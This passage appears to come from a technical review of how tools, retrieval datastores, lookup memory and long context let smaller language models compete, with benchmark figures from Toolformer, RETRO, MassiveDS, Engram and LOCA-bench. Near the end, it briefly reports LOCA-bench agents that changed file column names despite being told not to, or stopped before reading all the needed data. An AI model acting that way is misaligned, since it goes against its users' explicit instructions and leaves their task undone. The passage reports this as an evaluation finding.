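That figure comes from controlled datasets of simple facts under good conditions. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), the models that reached 2 bits per parameter had seen each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, the figure drops to 1 bit. Storing each weight in eight bits makes little difference, but compressing it to four bits reduces capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter, or 4.9 billion bits for the 7-billion-parameter model. People often compress small models this far to run them on a laptop, so the reduction matters for the small-model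 claim. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later, higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give the same model 25 billion bits.

Even at the lower figures, a small model has room for a lot of general knowledge, but its weights are much worse at storing facts that the training text mentions only a few times. A mixture-of-experts model can add storage without much more computation per answer. In Allen-Zhu and Li's test with 32 experts, such a model used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, and its capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3.

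A fact a model has stored may still be hard to use. In one test in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), Qwen3-4B read 30 made-up facts twenty times, with its weights changing as it read. Afterward it recalled all of them when the question used the training wording, but only half when the question was rephrased. With the facts in its prompt instead, it recalled 83%. Twenty passes over one wording is a crude way to train a model, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models can use stored knowledge flexibly after thorough training. But the crude method is closer to what a company could do quickly with this week's information.

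*In-Cell Learning* (2026) compared writing answers into a model's weights with retrieving them from an index, using a set of questions of which the unaided model missed 84%. Writing the answers into the weights raised accuracy to 82% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 90% for one with 4 billion. Retrieval from a clean index of single sentences reached 97% to 99%, but it lengthened prompts from 75 tokens to between 90 and 827. That index was also unusually favourable to retrieval, which missed more answers when the software cut documents into larger chunks or when a question required several facts, and searching millions of pages is harder still.

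### Handing over calculation

Researchers turned to tools for arithmetic early on. Toolformer (Schick et al., 2023) started from GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and the researchers kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then trained the model on the resulting text. On ASDiv, a set of school word problems, the trained model scored 40.4% with its calculator and 14.8% when the researchers disabled its tool calls. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no tools, scored 14.0%.

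The comparison with the disabled version better isolates the calculator's effect, because the weights are the same. The comparison with GPT-3 shows that a calculator can more than make up for a 26-fold difference in size on arithmetic. Wikipedia search did not do the same for general knowledge. Toolformer with search scored 48.8% on TriviaQA's quiz questions, while GPT-3 scored 65.9%.

*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why small models gain so much from such tools. It considers a model that must decide whether a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers below M. There are about 2M³ combinations of a, b and c, or two billion when M is 1,000. The paper's lemma states that a model that learns the task almost perfectly must store on the order of M³ bits of information about its training examples, and its theorem states that the model need not store any if a tool does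 the check.

Kang and colleagues describe this analysis as idealised. It depends on the strong assumption that the model memorises sums one by one, but a model that has learned the short rule for addition does not need to memorise individual sums. The theorem also assumes that the model already knows how to use the tool.

Their own pilot experiment suggests that memorising is only part of the explanation. Two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, checked calculations with three to ten three-digit numbers. Half of the calculations were correct, and the rest were wrong by up to 5%. The smaller model's accuracy fell sharply as the calculations got longer, and letting it write and run code largely prevented the drop. The larger model stayed accurate without code. There are more than 10^29 ways to choose ten three-digit numbers, so it can't have memorised the answers and must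 have learned some procedure for adding them. The smaller model probably lacked a reliable procedure, which the code interpreter supplied.

The full T1 system uses code to choose among many attempts at a maths problem. It works in four steps:

1. A small model writes up to 64 solutions.
2. For each solution, a small model writes a program that redoes the calculations, and the system discards the solution if the program finds an error.
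3. A second verifier, also a small model, scores the reasoning in the solutions that remain.
4. The system adds up the scores of solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher with this system than the 8-billion-parameter model did with no tool and only one attempt. This supports the harness claim but is weak evidence on the small-model claim, because the larger model lacked the same help and the small verifiers had learned from the outputs of larger models.

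Other comparisons in the paper are more informative. A 1-billion-parameter verifier with the code check did better than an 8-billion-parameter verifier without it. The code added about 611 tokens per solution to the 4,431 that the second verifier used, an increase of 14%. The advantage remained after Kang and colleagues adjusted for the extra tokens. The gains were clearest in algebra, number theory and counting, but the code check made results slightly worse in geometry and on the hardest problems.

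A calculation from their analysis shows why a better verifier can help more than further attempts. Suppose half of a model's attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 80% of the correct ones. If it also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, the chosen answer is correct about 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 67% of the time after many attempts, and further attempts won't raise that. If using code reduces the share of wrong answers it accepts to 5%, the figure rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05) = 94%.

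### Solutions too long to write out

A model can do arithmetic without a tool, though less reliably. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) argues that tools also let a model find solutions that a text-only model could not produce in practice.

Lin and Xu start from an earlier theoretical result that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make a model's existing solutions more or less likely, but can't create a solution that had no chance of appearing before. They first prove that a tool can get around this limit. They imagine a problem whose solution includes the output of a random function. A tool can look up this output, but a text-only model has to guess it, and its chance of guessing m bits correctly is 2^(-m). A large enough m puts this chance below any minimum probability worth caring about.

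This proof is sound, but its example nearly guarantees the conclusion, because the tool holds information that the model cannot work out. The example is closer to looking up an unknown fact than to doing mathematics.

Their second argument, about length, matters more for reasoning. A program that checks every whole number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens to write. A model doing the same checks in text would need at least one token per number, or ten million in total, which is ten times the largest context window Anthropic offers. For any token limit, there is a problem size beyond which the program still fits but the text version does not. Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to search engines, verifiers, and outside memory much larger than the context window.

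The argument compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, but a text-only model may find a shortcut. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to ten million, it can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead of a loop. So a tool is necessary only when a problem has no short solution or the model can't find one. The data also have to be outside the context window, because a large table that the model must read in full uses as many tokens with a code interpreter as without one.

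To see whether tools help on real problems, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to use a Python interpreter, using reinforcement learning on 10,000 maths problems. They tested it on AIME24 and AIME25, two years of an American school competition, and on Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very difficult olympiad-style problems. They measured pass@k, which is how often the model found the correct answer at least once in k attempts. A high pass@k at large k means that the model can find the solution, even if it seldom does.

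| Test | One attempt, text only | One attempt, with Python | 256 attempts, text only | 256 attempts, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME25 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts amount to two and three problems. Omni-MATH-512 is a more reliable test. On it, one attempt with Python did about as well as eight without. Over 256 attempts, 15.4% of the problems in the set were solved only with Python, and 1.8% only without it.

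The two models had different training, which weakens the comparison. The model with Python had gone through reinforcement learning, while the paper labels the text-only model as plain Qwen3-8B. Some of the gain on a single attempt may therefore come from the training. Training is less likely to explain the gain at 256 attempts, because earlier studies found that text-only reinforcement learning often leaves a model no better than the original, or even worse, when both get many attempts.

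The gain extended beyond problems that a standard algorithm can solve. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how much each problem depended on computation rather than mathematical insight. The gap was largest on the computational problems, but the model with Python was still about 9 percentage points ahead on the most abstract ones at 256 attempts. The model with Python sometimes used code to test a guess on a few cases before trying to prove it.

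### What the model still has to do

A tool helps little if the model doesn't know when to call it. Schick and colleagues found that models needed roughly 775 million parameters before they gained much from Toolformer's tools. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes tool use as a skill that models have to learn through training. This makes it harder to credit a gain to the harness alone. In Lin and Xu's experiment, the interpreter would have helped much less if the model had never learned to program.

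A model trained to use a tool won't necessarily use it well. Lin and Xu's model typically wrote about 4,000 tokens before it first ran any code, and did so only 1.3 times per problem. On one hard problem, it ran no code in four of 16 attempts. Lin and Xu then adjusted the training to reward earlier calls. The first call came after about 1,000 tokens, and calls rose to 3.3 per problem, but accuracy on AIME25 hardly changed. Apparently, either the model had already been calling the tool in most of the cases where it helped, or the extra calls did not address what it was getting wrong.

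When many tools are available, the model also has to pick the right one. Descriptions of thousands of tools would fill the context window, so developers often use retrieval to narrow the list first, as *TInR* (2026) explains. That search can miss the tool the job needs. In *Meta-Reasoning Improves Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Alazraki and Rei (2025) criticise systems that take whichever tool the model initially rates most likely, and found that collecting several candidates and comparing them works better.

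Models also struggle with tasks that need several tool calls in sequence. *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling* (Hao, Jin and colleagues) attributes many failures to models knowing too little about their tools, or not applying what they know. Giving models records of specific past uses produced strong and reliable gains, while general advice about what a tool is for helped only a little. A system with persistent memory could collect such records as it works.

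Even with the right tool, the model has to turn the problem into something the tool can solve. One of Lin and Xu's examples asks for how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b can fit inside a circle of radius a + b. The model used the fact that the angles at the centre add up to a full circle to derive an equation in one unknown. This reduced the problem to checking whether the equation had a solution for each pair. The model then wrote a short Python program to do this, and the interpreter tested all 10,000 pairs and counted 940.

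Finally, the model has to judge what its tools return. A program can run without errors and still answer the wrong question, and a search can return a passage about a different person with the same name. In T1, if a badly written check rejects a correct solution, no later step can recover it. *In-Cell Learning* found that combining retrieved passages with knowledge in the weights works better than either alone, provided the model is large enough to ignore a bad passage. The need for judgment is a more serious obstacle to the small-model claim than storage. A database can hold the facts that a small model has no room for, but the model still needs enough knowledge and skill to notice when the database has returned the wrong one.

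## Experiments on retrieval from very large collections

Most written knowledge is in ordinary text, where software has to estimate which of perhaps billions of passages are relevant to a question, whereas a database with a fixed layout returns exactly the record requested. To measure how much retrieving such passages helps a model, researchers have built searchable collections of more than a trillion tokens, called datastores.

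### From raw text to the prompt

MassiveDS is a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens that Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built for *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*. More than four-fifths of it is web pages, and the rest includes books, scientific papers, encyclopedias and code. Retrieval from it works in six steps:

1. Software cuts every document into chunks of 256 words.
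2. An embedding model, in this case one with 177 million parameters, reads each chunk and outputs one vector for it, called an embedding.
3. An index stores the vectors in a form that software can search.
4. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the index returns the chunks with the nearest vectors.
5. In some versions, a reranker, which is a slower and more accurate model, rescores the best few hundred chunks.
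6. The software places the top three chunks in the context window before the question, with the best one last.

The first three steps happen once, and the others happen for every question. An embedding model can embed the whole collection in advance because it processes each chunk separately from the question. A reranker takes the question and a chunk together as input, so it can't run in advance, and it is far too slow to run on the whole collection.

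Splitting one trillion tokens into chunks of 256, with one vector per chunk, gives about 3.9 billion vectors. If each vector has 1,024 dimensions, each stored as a two-byte number, the vectors take up about 8 terabytes, which fits on a few large disks. Searching them is harder than storing them, because an exact search would compare the question with every vector, which takes about four trillion multiplications. Large systems therefore usually search approximately, for example by grouping similar vectors in advance and checking only the most promising groups.

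An earlier method, kNN-LM (Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020), stored a vector for every token instead of every chunk. To predict the next word, it finds the places in the collection where the preceding text was most similar and blends the words that followed there with the model's own prediction. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* that storing these vectors takes 15 terabytes for the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which implies four bytes per number. Even at two bytes, the vectors would take about 8 terabytes, the same as chunk vectors for 250 times as much text.

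### RETRO

Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind designed RETRO to avoid this problem. After each chunk of 64 tokens, RETRO searches the datastore for similar chunks and fetches them along with the 64 tokens that followed each one in its original document. The model processes the retrieved text through extra internal layers, rather than in the prompt, as it predicts the next chunk. In a test on Wikipedia text, RETRO did slightly better than the researchers' own version of kNN-LM with about one sixty-fourth as many vectors.

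The full datastore held 1.75 trillion tokens, and its index took 93 terabytes. Borgeaud and colleagues compared the largest RETRO model (7.5 billion parameters) with Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) on the Pile, a varied collection of text. RETRO predicted the text better than both on most parts of the collection. Borgeaud and colleagues described its performance as comparable to that of GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 with 25 times fewer parameters. On mathematics problems and technical chat logs, however, RETRO was no better than a similar model without retrieval, perhaps because the retrieved chunks were not useful there.

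Predicting text well is only loosely related to doing tasks well. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, RETRO answered 45.5% correctly, compared with 30.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model without retrieval and 51.4% for an existing system that also used retrieval. The much larger models that RETRO beat in the Pile comparison had no datastore, so that result supports the harness claim but provides little evidence about the small-model claim.

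Leakage is also a problem, because a model can do well by copying if the datastore contains the test text or a near copy. On the Wikipedia text, RETRO's perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing among at each step) was 19.0 when it searched only Wikipedia and 3.9 when it searched the full datastore. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute part of this drop to copies that their filter missed. When they scored only passages that shared at most eight consecutive tokens with their nearest matches, RETRO still beat the model without retrieval. They concluded that leakage explained a modest fraction of the gains.

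Shao and colleagues found that the benefit of retrieval for predicting text came mainly from wording shared between the retrieved documents and the test text, though some of it survived a very strict filter. They also found that the kind of filter RETRO used lets near-identical documents through. RETRO's comparison with models 25 times larger therefore probably overstates how much retrieval helps on new text. Their filters made little difference to accuracy on Natural Questions, so leakage is less of a worry for question answering.

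In the RETRO experiments, Borgeaud and colleagues also added retrieval to models that had already been trained without it. They froze the original weights and trained only the new retrieval layers, which made up less than 10% of the weights in the largest model. This training used 3% as much text as the original training, and the resulting models performed nearly as well as models trained with retrieval from the start.

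### Where a small model with a datastore wins

The MassiveDS experiments are closer to current practice because they use ordinary models and put the retrieved text in the prompt. Shao and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, alone and with retrieval from several datastores. Their tests included MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams.

| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | MassiveDS |
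|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| Natural Questions | 26.6% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | 45.8% | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| MedQA | 36.6% | 38.5% | 39.4% |

On the first two tests, which ask for facts, accuracy kept rising as the datastore grew. With a datastore of fewer than 100 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model beat both the 13-billion-parameter version and the newer Llama-3 8B, neither of which used retrieval. On MMLU and MedQA, the small model with a datastore never matched the larger model without one. Shao and colleagues suspect that these exams need more reasoning, and that MassiveDS lacks the textbooks and medical literature that would help most.

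Retrieval also saves training compute. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and reading a token without training takes two. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a token therefore takes about 120 times as much compute as embedding that token with the 177-million-parameter model. When Shao and colleagues compared systems built with equal training compute, those that used part of it to build a datastore did better. The comparison leaves out the compute used to answer questions, which retrieval increases because the model has to read the extra text every time.

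How good the central model has to be depends on the task. The experiments included two families of open models: Pythia, trained on up to 300 billion tokens, and OLMo, trained on up to 2 trillion or more. With retrieval, both improved along much the same curve on the two fact tests. Models apparently learn early in training to find a name or date in a passage. On MMLU and MedQA, where a model also has to reason about what it retrieves, Pythia models stayed near random guessing even with 12 billion parameters and a datastore, while OLMo models gained steadily.

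Search quality was another limit. Shao and colleagues fetched 500 chunks per question and used a reranker to select the best three, which raised accuracy. Replacing the reranker with an ideal one that had access to the correct answer raised accuracy considerably further. Useful chunks were often among the 500, but the original reranker didn't place them in the top three.

Better data and search can extend the gains from retrieval to harder tests. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) introduced CompactDS, a smaller datastore of varied sources that runs on one machine. The system searches approximately, then compares the best candidates exactly. One round of retrieval improved results on every dataset tested, for models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The weak results on reasoning in 2024 were therefore partly due to the datastore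 and the search. Large models gained as well as small ones, so the results are not evidence that retrieval lets small models catch up.

### How much text is enough

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to study the trade-off between training and retrieval. The models had 30 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The datastores held up to 20 billion tokens of similar web text. Across tests, a datastore with one token per parameter (3 billion tokens for the largest model) gave a median of 91% of the largest observed gain from retrieval.

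Much of the apparent conflict with the steady gains from MassiveDS is a matter of scale. In the formula that Singh and colleagues fitted, the gain is proportional to log(1 + ηR), where R is the size of the datastore in billions of tokens and η is a constant of about a million. The logarithm is 13.8 for a billion tokens and 20.7 for a trillion. Making the datastore a thousand times larger therefore increases the gain by only half, but the line still keeps rising on the logarithmic axis that Shao and colleagues used for their charts. The extrapolation is rough, because a trillion tokens is fifty times the size of the largest datastore that Singh and colleagues tested, and their data didn't determine η precisely. The sources also differ, since MassiveDS includes specialised collections and Singh and colleagues used only web text.

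The evidence for the small-model claim also depends on the measure used. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in small, lightly trained models, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests most in larger, better-trained ones. A retrieved passage may raise the probability a small model gives the right answer from 1% to 10% while a wrong answer still ranks higher. On these tests, retrieval tended to widen the accuracy gap between smaller and larger models rather than close it. The largest model tested was small by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones.

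Singh and colleagues also filled some datastores with text that the models had already seen in training. For models with at least 728 million parameters, this text produced 72% to 92% of the gain from new text. Retrieval thus helps mostly by supplying information that was in the model's training data but that it couldn't reliably recall. New text added the most when training had been short.

### Lookup memory inside the model

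A different design builds the lookup into the model itself. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a module from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. At each position in the text, Engram uses a fixed formula to turn the last two tokens, and the last three, into addresses in a very large table of vectors learned during training. A gate then compares the retrieved vectors with the context so far and reduces their influence if they don't fit. The gate opens most at the end of names and stock phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" or "By the way".

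The researchers tested whether such a table is a better use of parameters than more experts in a mixture-of-experts model. They kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed, and varied the table's share of the inactive parameters, meaning those not used for a given token. Performance was best when the table got about 20% to 25% of them. Giving it nearly all of them made the model worse, because a lookup can't replace computation that depends on context.

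Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens, one with a table and one without. The table raised the score on MMLU from 57.4% to 60.4% and on TriviaQA from 48.8% to 50.7%. Surprisingly, the gain was larger on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 50.9% to 55.9%.

The proposed explanation is that ordinary models use up their early layers recognising familiar phrases. In one published example, a model needed about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person. A lookup does this almost immediately and leaves the remaining layers free for other work. Measurements of the models' internal states support this explanation, since the fifth layer of the model with the lookup table most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without it.

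When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off, the model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. Facts and reading skill seem to be largely separate in this model. The test exaggerates the separation somewhat, because the model had never learned to work without the table.

Engram's table can also be stored in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on an AI chip. The addresses depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the vectors before the model uses them. In a test that measured only speed, a table of 100 billion parameters slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 2.8%. In the accuracy tests, enlarging the table from 5.7 billion to 18.5 billion parameters raised the MMLU score by only 0.2 points, although Cheng and colleagues think the larger table would have helped more with longer training.

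These results partly support the designs of Altman and Karpathy, which separate knowledge from reasoning. But Engram's table is part of the weights, so nobody can add last week's news to it by inserting a document, and it provides no sources to cite. It is more an alternative to other ways of building a model than to retrieval.

### What one vector can't represent

Retrieval with one vector per document has a mathematical limit. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions the vectors need so that, for every possible set of k documents from a collection of n, some query returns that set. They also required the lowest-scoring document in the set to score at least 2γ higher than the highest-scoring document outside it.

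The proof works by packing spheres. All the vectors have length 1, and each set of documents needs its own query vector. Two queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so spheres of radius γ around the queries don't overlap. All of these spheres fit inside one sphere of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the large sphere has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of the small ones, which gives

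d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets.

A million documents form about 500 billion possible pairs. With a margin of γ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 12 dimensions for pairs and 3,296 for sets of 1,000 documents. Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

Real systems need more dimensions than this minimum. Weller and colleagues had a computer adjust the vectors directly, without using any text, until every pair of documents had a query that returned it. From small cases, they extrapolated that 1,024 dimensions would suffice for about 4 million documents and 4,096 for about 250 million. A trillion-token datastore has 3.9 billion chunks, more than either figure. However, requiring a system to return every possible set is a severe test, since users would never ask for most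 of them. The theorem also doesn't identify which sets a given system will miss.

Weller and colleagues created a dataset called LIMIT to test whether the problem arises with simple language. It has 50,000 short documents that list things a person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes apples?" Each query has two correct documents. These all come from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results. Even when they searched only the 46 documents, none could reliably place both correct ones in the top 20.

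The LIMIT results mostly show that trained embedding models fall far short of what their dimensions would allow. Freely adjusted vectors handled the 46 documents with just 12 dimensions, and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096, so the theorem alone can't explain scores this low. Unfamiliar material wasn't the main cause either, because training a model on similar examples barely helped.

There are several ways round the limit, each with its own weakness:

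- Some systems store several vectors per document, often one per token. The one that Weller and colleagues tested did much better than the single-vector models but was far from solving LIMIT. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?*, show that this design has a similar limit, only a higher one. It also brings back some of the storage cost that chunks removed.
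- Keyword search in effect gives every word its own dimension. BM25, a standard method, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. When the researchers replaced words in the 46 documents with synonyms, its score fell by almost 90%, while that of one leading embedding model fell by 39%.
- A language model can read the candidates directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly with the 46 documents in its context window, but no model can read billions of chunks this way.
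- A model can learn to write the identifier of the right document. Zhang and colleagues prove that this avoids the limit in theory, but it doesn't consistently beat embeddings in practice. Because the model stores the collection in its weights, adding documents generally means more training.

An agent can also search repeatedly. For a query like "novels from 1849 or novels by George Sand", one vector has to be close to two unrelated groups of books, but an agent can search for each group separately and merge the results. Splitting wouldn't help with "Who likes apples?", which has only one condition, so the agent would do better to switch to keyword search and try synonyms if it found nothing. Weller and colleagues did not test agents, so how much of the loss agents would recover is unknown.

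### What a research-scale system would need

A system that did research over months would need to keep its datastore current. Borgeaud and colleagues estimate that updating a datastore takes orders of magnitude less compute than retraining a model. A billion new tokens a day would add only about 8 gigabytes of vectors. Changing the embedding model takes more compute, because vectors from different models aren't comparable and the system must embed the whole collection again. Embedding a trillion tokens with the 177-million-parameter embedding model would take about 41 days on one chip running at 100 trillion operations a second, or less than a day on fifty chips.

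Search is already fast. RETRO's software could query a database of about 2 trillion tokens in 10 milliseconds, so a hundred searches would take a second. Reading the results is slower and costs more. If each search returns three 256-word chunks, or about 1,000 tokens, the model reads around 100,000 tokens over a hundred searches, which is a tenth of Claude's largest context window.

Many research questions also need searches in sequence, because the second query depends on what the first one found. The chance of failure grows with each search unless the agent notices failures and tries again. A reworded query to the same embedding model may well fail for the same reason, so a retry is more useful if it uses a different kind of search.

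There is little direct evidence on repeated search. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, one round of retrieval from CompactDS matched or beat Search-o1, an agent that searches the web as it reasons. But the CompactDS experiments matched or exceeded Search-o1's published scores even without retrieval, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated search. The tests also used exam-style questions, which contain everything needed to write the first query, so they are a poor substitute for tasks like tracing a claim through several papers.

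The choice of sources may matter more than their number. On Natural Questions, Wikipedia alone worked as well as all of MassiveDS, because annotators took the reference answers from Wikipedia. A datastore of only physics and mathematics papers slightly lowered accuracy on TriviaQA. Removing duplicates helped as the collection grew. Retrieval for research is harder because published studies often contradict one another, whereas the questions in these tests have settled answers. Since an embedding measures only whether a passage is about the question, a retracted paper can score as high as the study that refuted it. The system therefore also needs dates, retraction notices and some record of which sources have proved reliable.

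## Experiments on very long context

Instead of retrieving a few passages, a system can have the model read a whole collection or the whole history of a long job, so that no search can miss the important page. Developers now sell context windows of a million tokens, and much of the engineering behind them has gone into making that length affordable. Whether a model can use everything it reads depends heavily on the task.

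### What length costs

In each layer of a transformer, every token has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The model compares each token's query with the keys of every token up to and including that one, then averages their values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best. This is called attention. Each layer runs many attention "heads" in parallel, and each head makes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens. That is about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so a text 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from DeepSeek, describes this quadratic growth as a prohibitive bottleneck for very long contexts.

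Memory is the other cost. The software stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and its size in bytes per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 is for one key and one value. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number stores 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kilobytes, for each token. A million tokens take 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes of Llama 70B's weights. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each separate conversation needs its own cache. The model also has to go through the whole cache for every token it writes. Hardware that reads 4 terabytes a second would spend about 0.08 seconds per token on that alone.

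### Three ways to reduce the cost

Sparse attention lets each token attend to a selection of the earlier text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a current model that uses it, with a window of a million tokens and 552 billion parameters, not counting a separate lookup table. The model merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into compressed entries. A small scoring component, the indexer, picks the entries most relevant to the current token, and the model attends only to those and the most recent text. Several layers share the same entries, stored as four-bit numbers.

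The part of the cache that grows with length takes 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens need 0.89 gigabytes, about 1/370 of the figure in the worked example. Computation per new token rises by only a quarter between 4,000 and 1 million tokens, although DeepSeek's count gives low-precision operations less weight. DeepSeek also reports that the model performs better than its predecessor, but the new model is much larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much the compression reduces accuracy. Choosing entries by a relevance score is a kind of retrieval inside the model, and it too can miss relevant entries. A trillion tokens of context, Altman's ideal, would still take up 890 terabytes for a single user, or 328 petabytes with the ordinary cache.

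Recurrent layers keep the computation per token constant, but their fixed-size state can't hold an arbitrarily long text exactly, so hybrid models keep some full-attention layers to look up exact details. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2025, has three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer. In the worked example, keeping a cache in only a quarter of the layers would reduce the total cache from 328 to 82 gigabytes, but it would still grow with every token.

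A more radical approach is to let the model learn from the text as it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model keeps training on its context by predicting each next token, which compresses the text into its weights. An earlier stage of training prepares the initial weights for this kind of learning. The time per token doesn't depend on context length, and at 128,000 tokens the method was 2.7 times faster than full attention and predicted the text better. However, a model that predicts well on average can still lose an exact figure from page 40, and many jobs need exact recall.

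### The advertised window and the usable one

A model may accept a million tokens and still use them badly. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, found that models answered questions best when the relevant document was at the beginning or end of the prompt, and worse when it was in the middle. RULER, a set of tests from 2024, added tasks such as tracing variables through a text, and many models fell well short of their advertised context length. NoLiMa (2025) removed the shared wording between the question and the hidden fact, so models could not find the fact by matching words, and scores had dropped steeply once the context reached 32,000 tokens. The models in these studies are long out of date.

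Scores on finding planted items have since come close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results on a test in which the model has to reproduce a particular one of eight similar pieces of text ("needles"), such as the third, from a very long conversation. Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to 1 million. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. These are OpenAI's own measurements, at whichever effort setting scored best, and include no models from other companies. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, thought OpenAI might have overcome one of the lasting problems of long context, but he had not yet tried the model.

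In a needle test, the amount of relevant text stays the same however long the rest becomes. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, argue that a model's usable length therefore depends on the task, and they sort tasks by how the work grows with the text:

- For a needle, the relevant text is constant.
- In OOLONG, a test made of long lists of questions, the model has to work out what category almost every line belongs to and then combine the results, so the work grows in proportion to the length.
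- In OOLONG-Pairs, the answer depends on nearly all pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the length.

GPT-5, which had a 272,000-token window, could reliably find a single needle, but it scored 44% on OOLONG at 131,000 tokens and 0.1% on OOLONG-Pairs at only 32,000. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do far better. However, OpenAI's announcement of Astra reports only needle tests for long context, and Astra's near-perfect score on them doesn't show how well it would combine evidence from every page of a long file.

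### Agents whose surroundings grow

An agent must also find the relevant text itself, and everything it opens stays in its context. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests this by keeping an agent's instructions the same while enlarging the environment. In one task, the agent collects final-exam details from a university's course website and from emails, and enters them in a spreadsheet. Software generates the courses, announcements and messages, so the researchers can make the environment as large as they like. They measure its size as the total number of tokens in the tool outputs that an agent would need to read.

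The benchmark has 15 such tasks at seven sizes from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five random versions of each. A script checks the final state of the environment and gives no partial credit. The table shows results for four of the seven models.

| Model | Window | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
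| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Part of the drop comes from windows that were too small. When an input was too long, the software cut off the oldest text, and Claude and DeepSeek then had to call tools again to recover it. Gemini did not have that problem. At the 128,000-token size, its average run was about 101,000 tokens, a tenth of its window, yet it failed nearly 80% of the time. Such short runs also suggest Gemini often stopped before it had read everything it needed.

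Records of individual runs show how agents fail. One agent had to find all the products in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Others changed the column names in a file despite being told not to, or ignored exam details in emails. Another read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 but later wrote it down as 2.46. A needle-in-a-haystack test would catch few of these errors.

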